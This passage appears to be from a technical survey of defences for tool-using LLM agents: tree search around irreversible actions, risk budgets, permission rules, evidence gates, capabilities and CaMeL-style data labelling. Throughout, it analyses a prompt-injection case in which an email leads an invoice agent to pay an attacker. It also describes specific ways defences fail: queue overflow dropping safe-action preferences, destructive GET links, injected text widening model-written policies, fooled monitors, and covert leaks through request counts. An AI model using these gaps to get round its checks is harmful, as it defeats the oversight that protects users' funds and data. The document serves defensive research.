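Search methods run their tools because real results are informative. When Yang and colleagues removed the score after execution, accuracy on GTA fell from 76.4% to 68.9%. Removing the forecast instead lowered it less, to 71.8%. In one task, a photographed sign gives the distance from London to Paris as 343 km, and the user wants it in miles. ToolTree's first attempt answers in kilometres and scores 0.2. By the tenth attempt, it has added a unit conversion and scores 0.9. Reading a photo and doing arithmetic change nothing outside the agent, so the poor attempts only use computing time. The experiments used only virtual endpoints supplied by the benchmarks and public test servers.

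Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, designed a tree search for websites that takes irreversible actions into account. They point out that earlier tree-search web agents, including LATS, assume the agent can reverse everything it does. WebOperator divides a website's state into a temporary part, such as the scroll position and the open tabs, and a persistent part, such as the server's data and the browser's cookies. An action is destructive if it changes the persistent part. The search repeats these steps:

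1. The model proposes up to three actions for the current page, each from a different version of the prompt. The program rejects impossible ones, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. The model scores each action by how far it would advance the task, without running it. The program adds the actions to a queue that also holds untried actions from earlier pages.
3. Simple rules flag actions that look destructive.
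4. The planner picks an action, normally a safe one if any is available.
5. If the action belongs to an earlier page, the agent returns to that page.
6. The agent runs the action while the program watches the browser's network traffic. If the traffic indicates a destructive action, the program empties the queue, marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current page the new root of the tree.

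The rules in step 3 treat every action as safe if the user isn't logged in. If the user is logged in, they flag pressing Enter, which often submits a form, and clicking, but only on buttons, with exceptions for labels such as "back", "search" and "export". The check in step 6 relies on the type of request the browser sends. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

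In the invoice example, "Pay" is a button, so WebOperator would flag B and normally run A first. This soft gate only postpones B, though. If no safe action is left, the planner may run the highest-scoring destructive one. The pseudocode also drops the preference for safe actions when the queue exceeds its limit, which was four actions in the experiments, or contains more than one destructive action. The action at the head of the queue can then run even if it is destructive. With up to three new candidates per page, the queue can exceed four on the second page. An email that leads the model to propose both paying and forwarding the invoice could also remove the preference, by putting two destructive actions in the queue.

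Previous agents returned to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying every action from the start. This is slow, and it may be impossible once an action has changed the server. WebOperator instead opens a new tab and goes to the nearest checkpoint, a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. It then repeats only the remaining small steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field, and compares each page with the version it stored earlier. If something important differs, it closes the tab and chooses another action. Otherwise, it continues in the new tab.

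Dihan and colleagues describe this procedure as a reliable backup when the rules miss a destructive action. It can reveal that a page has changed, but the new tab uses the same server as the old one, so it can't reverse a payment.

WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, using GPT-4o and at most 20 steps per task. WebPilot, the best earlier tree-search agent with the same model, completed 37.2%. That figure comes from WebPilot's own paper, and WebPilot's step limit applied to each subtask instead of the whole task. About 40% of WebOperator's successes involved at least one return to an earlier page. These figures don't measure how well either agent avoided harm.

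Only about 37% of the actions the rules flagged were destructive, according to the check after execution. These false alarms do little harm, because the agent merely postpones the action. The number of destructive actions the rules missed matters more for safety, and Dihan and colleagues don't report it. A link that cancels a subscription would pass the first check because it isn't a button. It would also pass the second if the site handled the cancellation with a GET request.

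On a smaller set of 155 tasks, an agent that proposed several actions without searching completed 54.8%, and adding plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%. Adding checkpoints and special handling for destructive actions left it at 51.6%. A new selection order, which postpones destructive actions among other changes, raised the rate to 58.7%, and checking pages in a second tab raised it to 60.0%. Recognising destructive actions therefore seems to have improved task completion only once the planner used that information to decide what to do first.

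### Trying calls in a resettable copy

In a resettable copy, the planner can save the state, try a call, look at the result and restore the state. It still needs some way of telling whether the result was safe. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, tested this kind of lookahead on a simulated household robot. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who introduced CC-POMCP.) The robot's planner is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images as well as text. At each step, the lookahead method does the following:

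1. It samples two candidate actions from the model and saves the simulator's state.
2. It runs the first candidate for one step and asks the same model to score the safety of the resulting scene from 0 to 1.
3. It restores the state and does the same with the second candidate.
4. It restores the state again and carries out the candidate with the higher score.

SafeBranch itself uses the reset during training instead. When a run breaks a safety condition, the program returns the simulator to the step responsible. GPT-4o explains the problem, and the robot's model proposes a safer action. Lee and colleagues then train the model to prefer this action to the original one, with the explanation removed from its input. After training, the model works without a critic or a search. They compared the methods on 32 tasks:

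| Method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Untrained model with lookahead | 21.9% | 0% |
| Trained model | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| Untrained model with a GPT-4o critic at every step | 65.6% | 40.6% |

Lookahead and the untrained model differed by one task in safe completions. On two larger sets of altered tasks, the two again scored about the same, at 6.1% against 5.1% and 4.4% against 4.8%, while the trained model reached 35.5% and 46.9%. Lookahead also cut the number of tasks the agent completed from 21 to 7 out of 32, and it took 10 to 12 minutes per task.

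The likely causes are the score and the short horizon. The score does not measure progress, so the planner may favour a harmless action that achieves nothing. A one-step horizon is also too short to reveal a hazard such as a tap left running, and 244 of the 321 safety conditions in the full benchmark apply only at the end of a run. The result with GPT-4o suggests that a better judge would also have helped.

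This test used a very shallow search, so it isn't evidence against planners such as C-MCTS, whose critic is trained to predict the total cost that follows an action. The comparison on the 32 tasks is also biased towards the trained model, because Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to choose which saved version of the model to report.

If an invoice agent searched in a mock mailbox and bank, the developer would have to block every route to the outside, since restoring the mailbox can't recall an email that has already reached a colleague. The planner also wouldn't learn what the colleague would do with a forwarded invoice, since the mock environment doesn't include that person.

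### Trying calls in a predicted world

If there is no copy, the planner can use a simulator that predicts the result of each call. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as this simulator, or world model, for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agent first retrieves tutorials relevant to its task. At each step it proposes several actions if it is uncertain and one if it is confident. The world model, given the tutorials as input, predicts the next few steps after each proposed action and ranks the predicted runs against one another. The agent carries out only the first action of the best run, then sees the real screen before predicting again.

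The tutorials are there because language models predict single steps better than whole procedures. When Mei and colleagues gave three models two possible next screens, the models picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models planned a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct procedure, as scored by another model. With the right tutorial, 85% to 95% matched.

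With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R-WoM completed 38.5% of a selection of desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. WebDreamer, which predicts without tutorials, completed 31.2%, and an agent with neither predictions nor tutorials completed 28.5%. The advantage was smaller on WebArena tasks, where R-WoM completed 34.6% and an agent that read the tutorials but made no predictions completed 32.8%. R-WoM's success rate peaked when it predicted about three steps ahead and then declined, while WebDreamer's stopped improving after two steps.

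R-WoM ranks the simulated runs by progress on the task, not by harm. A tutorial for a banking site explains which button to press but not whose account number is in the email. The world model would probably predict that B ends in a confirmation and rank it first, and the agent would then make the real payment. A developer could add a risk term to the ranking, but simulators are least reliable on the rare failures that matter most. The theft may also become apparent only after the last simulated step.

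### Exploring freely with limited authority

However an agent explores, it eventually has to take real actions, and a long task may need many of them. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, a way to limit the combined risk of these actions. Wang designed it for agents that create sub-agents, which may create their own. The same risk accounting would suit a planner whose branches draft tool calls without running them.

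Wang separates two trees. The sandbox tree contains every branch and can grow as large as the computing budget allows, but external controls must stop any branch from causing the catastrophe the developer wants to prevent while it is in the sandbox. The authority tree contains only the branches that have permission to take an action that could cause that catastrophe. In banking, for example, a branch can draft a transfer in the sandbox but needs authority to execute it. If the developer counts reading private data as a catastrophe, a branch needs authority for that too.

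The root starts with a total risk allowance $\delta$. A program called the governor, which the branches can't alter, handles each request for authority:

1. It records who is asking, for which action and with which arguments, so that none of these can change after approval.
2. It applies fixed permission rules and refuses a request that breaks them, or asks a person to narrow it.
3. It computes a certificate $a_i$, an upper bound on the probability that the action causes a catastrophe.
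4. If $a_i$ is more than the branch's remaining allowance, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
5. Otherwise it deducts $a_i$ and authorises one execution. If the branch wants to retry, it needs a new certificate and pays again.

Let $H_i$ be the event that the $i$-th approved action causes a catastrophe. Let $\mathcal F_{i-1}$ be everything the governor could observe before approving that action, including the information the agent used to select it. Wang requires that

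$$\mathbb P(H_i \mid \mathcal F_{i-1}) \le a_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i a_i \le \delta$$

and proves that the chance of any catastrophe during the task is then within the allowance:

$$\mathbb P\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big) \le \delta$$

The proof adds up the probabilities of the individual catastrophes, and this sum is never smaller than the chance that at least one occurs. The branches don't have to be independent, and the tree can grow in any direction and to any depth. The theorem assumes that the sandbox blocks the harm, that the definition of catastrophe covers everything the developer wants to prevent, that nobody has compromised the governor, and that every certificate is valid.

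Suppose the allowance for the invoice task is 0.05 and a payment to the supplier's verified account has a valid certificate of 0.01. The root keeps 0.02, gives 0.02 to a payment branch and gives 0.01 to an email branch. Whatever a node gives away is subtracted from its own allowance, so no branch can increase the total by copying its allowance to its descendants. The payment branch drafts fourteen versions of the transfer in the sandbox, which uses none of its allowance. It executes the best one, which leaves it with 0.01. The bank's server reports an error, and the branch uses the remaining 0.01 to try again. The governor refuses a third attempt, even though the root and the email branch still hold 0.03 between them. It would refuse to pay the account in the email at any point, because that payment's certificate of 0.40 exceeds the whole allowance.

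If the governor deducted 0.01 from the allowance each time a branch created a draft, the allowance would run out after five drafts. Wang simulated the effect of this limit with randomly generated candidates. Choosing the best of fourteen instead of the best of five raised the chosen candidate's average value, after accounting for computation, from 0.697 to 0.737.

Wang also calculates what could happen if authority spread from branch to branch without a fixed allowance. Suppose each branch with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it passes authority to an average of 0.6 children, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the tree is 1.2%. With an average of one child it is 9.7%, and with 1.4 it is 51.9%. In the last case, making each branch 500 times safer still leaves 51.1%, because the tree may never stop growing. The figures are only a guide, since a real task ends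 and its branches may fail together. They do suggest limiting the number of branches with authority rather than the number of ideas. An agent can draft three candidates for every branch with authority and still keep the average below one child if, on average, fewer than a third of the candidates receive authority.

The hardest assumption to meet is that each action has a valid certificate. A learned monitor's risk score doesn't provide one, even if the monitor is calibrated, because the agent doesn't pick its branches at random. In Wang's counterexample, half of all branches are harmless and half carry a risk of $2r$. A monitor that scores every branch at $r$ is right on average, but if the agent activates only dangerous branches, each has a true risk of $2r$. With $r = 0.01$, the governor would approve five such actions under an allowance of 0.05. If the actions are independent, the chance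 of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%, almost twice the 5% limit the theorem is supposed to guarantee.

Tree search makes this kind of selection likely, because it favours quick branches such as the fraudulent payment. A developer would have to calibrate the monitor on the requests that reach the governor. Wang doesn't show how to learn a valid certificate, and warns that a strategic attacker may break one based on past data. Both of Wang's numerical studies use synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how much useful work a language-model agent could do under such an allowance.

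## How do typed schemas and permission rules check a tool call?

Wang's governor can approve an action only if someone has bounded its chance of causing a catastrophe, and for most tool calls nobody knows how to do that. A permission rule can refuse a payment because the account isn't in the address book, without the developer having to estimate how likely fraud is.

### From the model's output to the bank

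Suppose the invoice agent decides to pay the account in the email (B), and the model outputs this request:

```
{"tool": "send_money", "payee": "ACCT-7781", "amount": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The request is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. It is only text, and no money moves until the agent program acts on it. A program that checks calls takes it through five steps:

1. Parse. The program reads the text as JSON and looks up the tool. It rejects a request with a missing bracket or an unknown tool name.
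2. Check types. It compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments, their types and which of them the call must include. An amount of "four thousand" fails because the schema asks for a number.
3. Check limits. It tests each value against a permitted range or list, such as an amount between 0 and 10,000.
4. Check the permission policy. It applies the rules that hold for this user and this task.
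5. Run or refuse. It sends the bank exactly the arguments it has checked, or it refuses the call and tells the agent or the user.

One language can express the checks in steps 2 to 4. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of permission rules for agents built on JSON Schema, the standard that OpenAI and other providers already use to define tools. A tool's schema is the same for everyone who uses it, while a permission policy can differ between users and between tasks.

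### What a schema catches and misses

Whether B passes step 2 depends on the type the developer chose for the payee. The simplest choice is a string, which allows any text. A stricter schema accepts only entries in the user's address book.

| Call | Payee is any string | Payee is an address-book entry |
|---|---|---|
| No payee given | Refused | Refused |
| The attacker's account (B) | Passes | Refused |
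| The supplier's account with a digit misread | Passes | Refused, unless it matches another entry |
| Another supplier with a similar name | Passes | Passes |
| The right supplier, but the invoice is already paid | Passes | Passes |
| The supplier's new account, not yet in the address book | Passes | Refused |

A type between the two could require text in the format of an account number. It would reject "the usual supplier" as a payee but accept B, because the attacker's account is real and its number has the right format.

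The developer can go further than a list of permitted accounts by leaving the account number out of the call. The agent could name an entry, such as "supplier 12", and the payment program could fill in the number. The call would then have no field into which the model could copy an account number from an email.

Neither schema catches the payment to the wrong supplier or the second payment of the same invoice, because both are valid calls as the schemas define them. To catch them, the program would need to check which supplier sent the invoice and what the agent has already paid.

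Schemas also provide little protection when a tool is very general. Shi and colleagues note that a tool may be anything from a single function to a whole command-line application. If a tool's only argument is a command, the type "string" permits every command the computer can run. Replacing such a tool with several narrow ones would usually work better than looking for a cleverer schema.

### Why the check sits outside the model

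The model reads the system prompt and an attacker's email in the same context, so it may follow the email's instructions instead of a rule in the prompt. A program that compares an account number with a list doesn't process the email, so those instructions can't override its check.

The check must also cover every route to the tool. Shi and colleagues offer two ways to install Progent. An agent's developer can use it as a library that wraps each tool with a few lines of code. The user of a finished product can run it as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, without changing the agent's code. The proxy checks only calls that leave the agent. If the product has a built-in browser, the agent could log in to the bank's website and pay the attacker, and no call to `send_money` would pass through the proxy. The library can also wrap built-in tools.

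Some planners, such as LATS and ToolTree, run tools while they search, so the wrapper has to check every tool call, not just the action chosen at the end.

### Progent's rule language

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the agent. The default fallback returns a message with the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

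A policy for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
allow   read_email
allow   lookup_payee
forbid  send_money  when not (payee in address_book)
                    fallback: tell the agent "Unknown payee. Look it up first."
forbid  send_money  when amount > 5000
                    fallback: ask the user
allow   send_money  when currency == "EUR"
```

The program takes the rules for the requested tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the call. If no rule's conditions hold, the program blocks the call.

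Looking up the payee (A) passes. The first forbid rule blocks B, and the agent gets the message about an unknown payee. It can then look up the supplier and request a payment to the real account. Neither forbid rule stops that request, and the last rule allows it. The program blocks forwarding the invoice (C) because no rule mentions that tool. For the same reason, the agent can't add the attacker's account to the address book, even if it has a tool for editing contacts.

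The policy would still let the agent pay the same €4,000 invoice twice, because Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, and both payments have the same arguments. The developer can handle this with an update that changes the rules during the task, for instance by removing permission to pay after the first successful payment. Updates can also add permissions. In an example from Shi and colleagues, each account that a trusted lookup tool returns joins the list of permitted payees. If that list started empty, the invoice agent could not pay anyone before looking them up.

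The first version of Progent, from April 2025, came with two tools for finding mistakes in rules. A type checker reports conditions that make no sense for an argument, such as asking for the first element of something that isn't a list. An overlap analyser checks whether a single call could satisfy both rules in any pair written for the same tool. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

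Suppose the user pays €6,000 in rent each month and adds a rule allowing payments to the landlord. The analyser would warn that this rule overlaps with the €5,000 limit. Since forbid rules take precedence, the program would still stop the rent payment and ask the user. The first version also gave rules priority numbers, so the user could have ranked the landlord rule above the limit. Many overlaps are intentional, including the one between the limit and the general permission to pay in euros, so the analyser only warns about them. Neither tool would detect a limit mistakenly set to €50,000 instead of €5,000.

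Even a correct policy leaves some attacks open. Progent checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user. The agent could falsely report that the supplier has a new account, and the user might then pay the attacker manually. Progent also can't stop an attacker from steering the agent towards one permitted option over another, such as one of two legitimate hotels. A rule checks an argument's value but not where the value came from, so some systems label data and keep the labels attached as the agent uses it.

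### Letting a model write the policy

A rule against deleting a database can hold for every task. Other rules depend on the task, and few users would write a new policy each time they ask for something. Progent can have a language model write these rules:

1. The model sees the list of tools and the user's request, and writes the first set of rules for the task. It hasn't yet seen anything an outsider wrote.
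2. After a tool call, the model sees the request and the call, but not the result. It says whether the result could make an update necessary.
3. If so, it sees the result as well and writes new rules, which may be narrower or wider than the old ones.

Rules that people wrote for all tasks stay as they are, but a general allow rule gives no protection here. If it permits payments only to payees in the address book, the model can add a second allow rule with a different payee, and one matching allow rule is enough for the call to pass. A forbid rule does protect the user because the program checks it first, so the policy above forbids unknown payees instead of just allowing known ones.

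The third step is the weak one because its safety depends on the model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results, as Villa, Kohno and colleagues point out in their formal analysis, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026). If the model fails to filter them out, it may relax the rules for the attacker, and the program would then enforce the relaxed rules as strictly as the original ones. Step 2 helps because the attacker can't influence a decision made without the tool result, but the invoice agent will often need a rule update after reading an email.

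Villa and colleagues recommend a separate model that evaluates updates in isolation from the agent. This involves the same trade-off as a risk estimator. The model has to read the email to judge whether a new fact justifies the update, but the email can then mislead it.

Their analysis describes Progent's earlier design. The current version runs an SMT solver after step 3 to check whether an update narrows or expands what the agent may do. Progent applies narrowing updates automatically, but expansions need approval. The developer can set it to refuse all expansions, approve them all, or ask a person. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

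This removes much of the dependence that Villa and colleagues criticise, since a fooled model can no longer widen the agent's permissions on its own. But the first set of rules still matters a great deal. The user's request to pay the invoice doesn't name an account, so the model may begin with a rule that allows payments to anyone. If it then read the email and restricted payments to ACCT-7781, the solver would correctly classify the change as a narrowing, the program would apply it without asking, and the agent could make only the fraudulent payment. The attacker would gain no new permission, because the first policy already allowed B. The general rule forbidding payments to unknown payees would block B however the model rewrote the other rules.

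If the model instead starts by allowing no payees, adding ACCT-7781 is an expansion, and the user has to decide whether to allow it. The protection then depends on the user's attention, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user can undo it by approving the wrong update.

### Actions that need evidence

Rules on arguments work less well for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because its call may be a click at a pair of coordinates. A schema can confirm that both coordinates are numbers and that the point is on the screen, but the danger depends on which button is there. The model may also act on an incorrect interpretation of the page, even without any injected instruction.

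Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, use the term hallucination-to-action conversion for cases where a system allows an action because of a claim that lacks adequate support. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed CVaR-MCTS.) They propose making the conditions for each action explicit and requiring outside evidence for every condition. They call each condition a predicate, meaning a statement that is either true or false.

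The schemas cover five actions: clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending a message and extracting data from a document. Each schema has three or four predicates. For a click, the labelled element must exist at the click's coordinates, match the user's task and come from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the body must reflect what the user wanted, and the user must have permitted the attachment.

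The model can propose an action but can't certify that any of its predicates hold. Separate programs called verifiers do that by examining the original page or document. One reads the page's code, another recognises text in the image, and a third reads the accessibility tree, the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. When a verifier finds support for a predicate, it issues a certificate that records the observation's type and value, its location on the page, the source, the verifier, the time, a confidence score and a trust label. Wang's certificates, by contrast, put a bound on a probability.

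The trust label matters because a certificate can accurately describe content from an untrusted source. For example, a verifier may report with 0.93 confidence that an image contains the words "Pay Vendor A". The report is correct, but anyone could have written those words, so the certificate is labelled untrusted and can't authorise a payment.

A gate then compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action only if every predicate has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. It prompts the user if evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. It blocks the action if evidence contradicts it or a required trusted source is missing.

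None of the five schemas covers bank transfers, but a developer could write one with three predicates: the account belongs to the supplier, the amount matches the invoice, and the user asked for this payment. For B, a text-recognition program would find ACCT-7781 in the email, but its certificate would be untrusted. A trusted certificate would have to come from the address book, which lists a different account for the supplier. The gate would therefore block B whether or not the email contained an injected instruction.

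### Adding up the errors

The gate itself follows fixed rules, but it can still let a bad action through in three ways. The schema may leave out a predicate that matters. The agent may have a route around the gate. Or a verifier may certify something false. Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that unsupported text from the model gets an action $a$ allowed when the gate should have blocked it or asked the user:

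$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \sum_{p \in U(a)} e_p + m(a) + b(a)$$

Here $U(a)$ is the set of predicates that the schema checks but that lack real support for this action, and $e_p$ is the probability that the gate still receives an acceptable certificate for such a predicate $p$. The other two terms, $m(a)$ and $b(a)$, are the probabilities of a predicate missing from the schema and of a bypass. The proof adds the probabilities of all these failures, as Wang's does.

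If each of the three predicates for a transfer has an error rate of 1% and all three are unsupported, the sum is $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03$. Adding invented rates of 2% for a missing predicate and 0.5% for a bypass gives a bound of 5.5%. B has only one unsupported predicate, because the amount matches the invoice and the user asked for the payment, so its sum is 0.01 and its bound is 3.5%.

A payment with three false predicates is at least as hard to get through the gate as a payment with one, although the formula seems to imply the opposite. Adding a predicate to a schema never makes the gate more permissive, because the gate requires a certificate for every predicate. For the payment to get through, all three verifiers would have to be wrong at once. The probability of that is at most the smallest of the three error rates, which is 1%, and it is one in a million if the errors are independent.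 A developer can therefore get a tighter bound by replacing the sum with its smallest term.

The 1% error rate is harder to justify than the arithmetic, because a verifier that makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary pages may make them on every page an attacker has designed to fool it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' attacks fooled a verifier every time until they fixed the verifier. For a safety claim, $e_p$ therefore has to be the error rate on the attacker's pages.

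Several verifiers can check the same predicate. The gate then accepts it only if at least one reports a trusted source and none reports an untrusted one. If two verifiers err independently, each 1% of the time, both err in one case in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues multiply error rates this way for any number of verifiers, assuming only that each pair is independent. That assumption justifies the calculation for two verifiers, but three or more need to be independent as a group. Independence is also doubtful when all the evidence comes from one source. The invoice email's code and the image of it both come from the attacker, so both will show the false account number. Checking the address book is therefore more useful than reading the email a third time.

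Missing predicates may be the largest source of error for a new tool. Zhang and colleagues had experts list 50 predicates for 12 tools, then asked GPT-5.4 to write the schemas without examples. The model recovered 46% of the predicates under strict matching and 88% when the researchers grouped predicates with similar meanings. Attacking the schemas and repairing the gaps raised the 88% to 96%. An expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised it to 100%.

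These percentages can't be used directly in the bound, although the paper uses the same symbol for them and for a term in the bound. That term is the probability that an action's schema has any gap, while the test measured the share of all predicates that were missing. At 88%, six of the 50 predicates are missing, and if each belongs to a different tool, half of the 12 tools have an incomplete schema. The final 100% means that the schemas contain everything on the experts' list. If the experts forgot that an invoice might already have been paid, the schema could score 100% and the agent could still pay it twice.

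## How are capabilities granted, tracked and withdrawn?

A permission rule checks each use of a power the agent always holds. The invoice agent can request a payment to any account number, and the rule has to reject the wrong ones. With capabilities, the agent starts with no power to pay anyone and receives a separate grant for each account it may pay. Programmers of shared computers found out why this can be safer in the 1970s.

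### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing file. A customer who learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

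The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and its request to open a file didn't indicate which one it was using. Hardy explains that the compiler couldn't refuse all names in the system directory, because some people had good reason to write there, and that a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a file. Tymshare let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

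A capability solves this by combining a reference to one object with the right to use it in specific ways, such as reading or writing. In designs from the 1960s, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each computation, and the program referred to them by their position in the list. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name does not provide one.

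For the invoice agent, the attacker's account number corresponds to the billing file's name. Anyone can write ACCT-7781 in an email, and the agent has the authority to pay it because the user's bank login lets it pay any account. A developer could instead make the address-book lookup return a capability to pay only the supplier it finds. An email can contain an account number but not a capability, so the agent would have no way to pay the account in the email (B). If the lookup found the right supplier, the agent also couldn't pay another one with a similar name.

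A language model outputs text, so it can't hold an unforgeable capability itself. A program has to keep the capabilities, show the model short references to them, such as the address-book entry "supplier 12", and refuse any reference it didn't issue.

A weakness remains because a language model decides which capability to use after it has read the email, whereas Hardy's compiler has fixed code that uses one capability for statistics and another for debugging output. If the agent also holds a capability to refund a customer, the model could follow instructions in the email and send the money where they direct.

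### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted material. It has no tools and only returns values in a fixed format.
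- The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the plan, calls the tools and records where each value came from.

Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023, and CaMeL added a record of where each value comes from. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are labels attached to data. A label lists a value's sources and who may read it, but doesn't give anyone the power to act.

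For the request "Pay the invoice in my inbox", the privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = read_email("invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The attacker's account number passes through the system as follows:

1. The privileged model finishes the plan before the interpreter opens the email, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add or remove a step.
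2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns ACCT-7781 and 4000. Injected text could change these values, but the interpreter only stores them in variables and doesn't show them to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels both values as derived from the email.
5. Before it runs `send_money`, the interpreter gives the call and its labels to the policy for that tool, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that requires a trusted payee denies the payment.

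Without the labels, the interpreter would pay the attacker, because the plan says to pay whatever account the email contains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces this behaviour in a formal language. In its example, an agent takes a recipient's address from an email. The address keeps its untrusted label, and the injected text can't affect the message's subject or body. Its theorem guarantees that changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for trust. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

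Getting the correct payment through is harder. A better plan would take the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account in the address book, but the name also comes from the email. In CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, a value gets the least trusted label among the values it depends on, so the supplier's real account would inherit the email's label and the policy would block this payment too. If the user's request names the supplier, the name is part of the plan and this problem does not arise.

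The amount is harder to handle, because it normally appears only on the invoice. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data, so the agent could pay only amounts the user had stated. A more practical policy would accept an untrusted amount up to a limit.

Planning before reading also makes the agent less flexible. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on tasks without attacks. It completed 42.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 86.0% for an undefended agent. In AgentDyn, where agents have to revise their plans based on what they find, it completed none, compared with 68.3% for the undefended agent.

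CaMeL's policies also check a call only when it is about to run, so a long plan can do most of its work and then fail at the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, roughly one for each point in the program, and a model checker tests every path through them against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

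$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. The plan above would fail the check before the interpreter opened the email. The checker then returns the path that broke the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce an order of steps, such as confirming a security alert before disconnecting a computer. However, it doesn't track how many times a loop runs, so it may reject some safe plans. Limits on actual values can only be checked when the plan runs.

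### What CaMeL leaves open

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) examines the design from the viewpoint of a company that wants to deploy it. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes a stranger's text into the request gives that text directly to the privileged model. Like Progent, CaMeL doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so a summary of a document could repeat a hidden line asking the reader to forward the file.

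Information can leak without appearing in any call. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the site's access log can count the requests and learn the number. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

Running two models also takes time. At one to two seconds per model request, reading ten emails one by one can take more than ten seconds. Tallam and Miller claim that reusing old plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsers can halve the delay, but they cite only internal tests. A company with hundreds of tools also has to maintain a policy function for each, and these functions tend to become inconsistent.

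### Labels on tools

The interpreter needs someone to label the address book as trustworthy and the email as untrustworthy. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes such labels optional. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes making three labels compulsory: what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. The paper also uses the term "capabilities" for the first label, but that label only describes a tool and doesn't grant permissions.

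Their main example has no attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. A language model that checks outgoing mail might not notice that the appointment's title is sensitive. If the calendar tool labels the appointment private and the email tool is labelled as sending data outside, a program can block the message without understanding the title.

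Doshi and colleagues sort the rules that use these labels into four lists, shown here with examples for the invoice agent:

| List | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always refuses | An account number from an email must not reach the payment tool |
| Mustlist | Requires another step | After a payment, the agent must mark the invoice as paid |
| Allowlist | Permits without asking | Payments of up to €5,000 to an account in the address book |
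| Confirmation | Asks the user | Adding a supplier's new account |

The mustlist can require a call, whereas a Progent rule can only allow or forbid one. For the invoice agent, the mustlist would provide the record needed to prevent a second payment.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in Alloy, a language for logical models. Its analyser quickly found runs in which private data leaked when there were no rules, but found none among all runs up to a fixed length when the rules were added. This shows that the rules work if the labels are right, but the maker of a malicious tool could label it read-only. The proposed remedies are to use tools only from trusted vendors or to have someone certify the labels.

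### Ending a grant

An agent that needs access to something for one step often keeps it for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies this problem in coding agents and distinguishes four sets of actions, each contained in the one before:

| Set | Actions in it | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anything the installed tools can do | Payments to any account |
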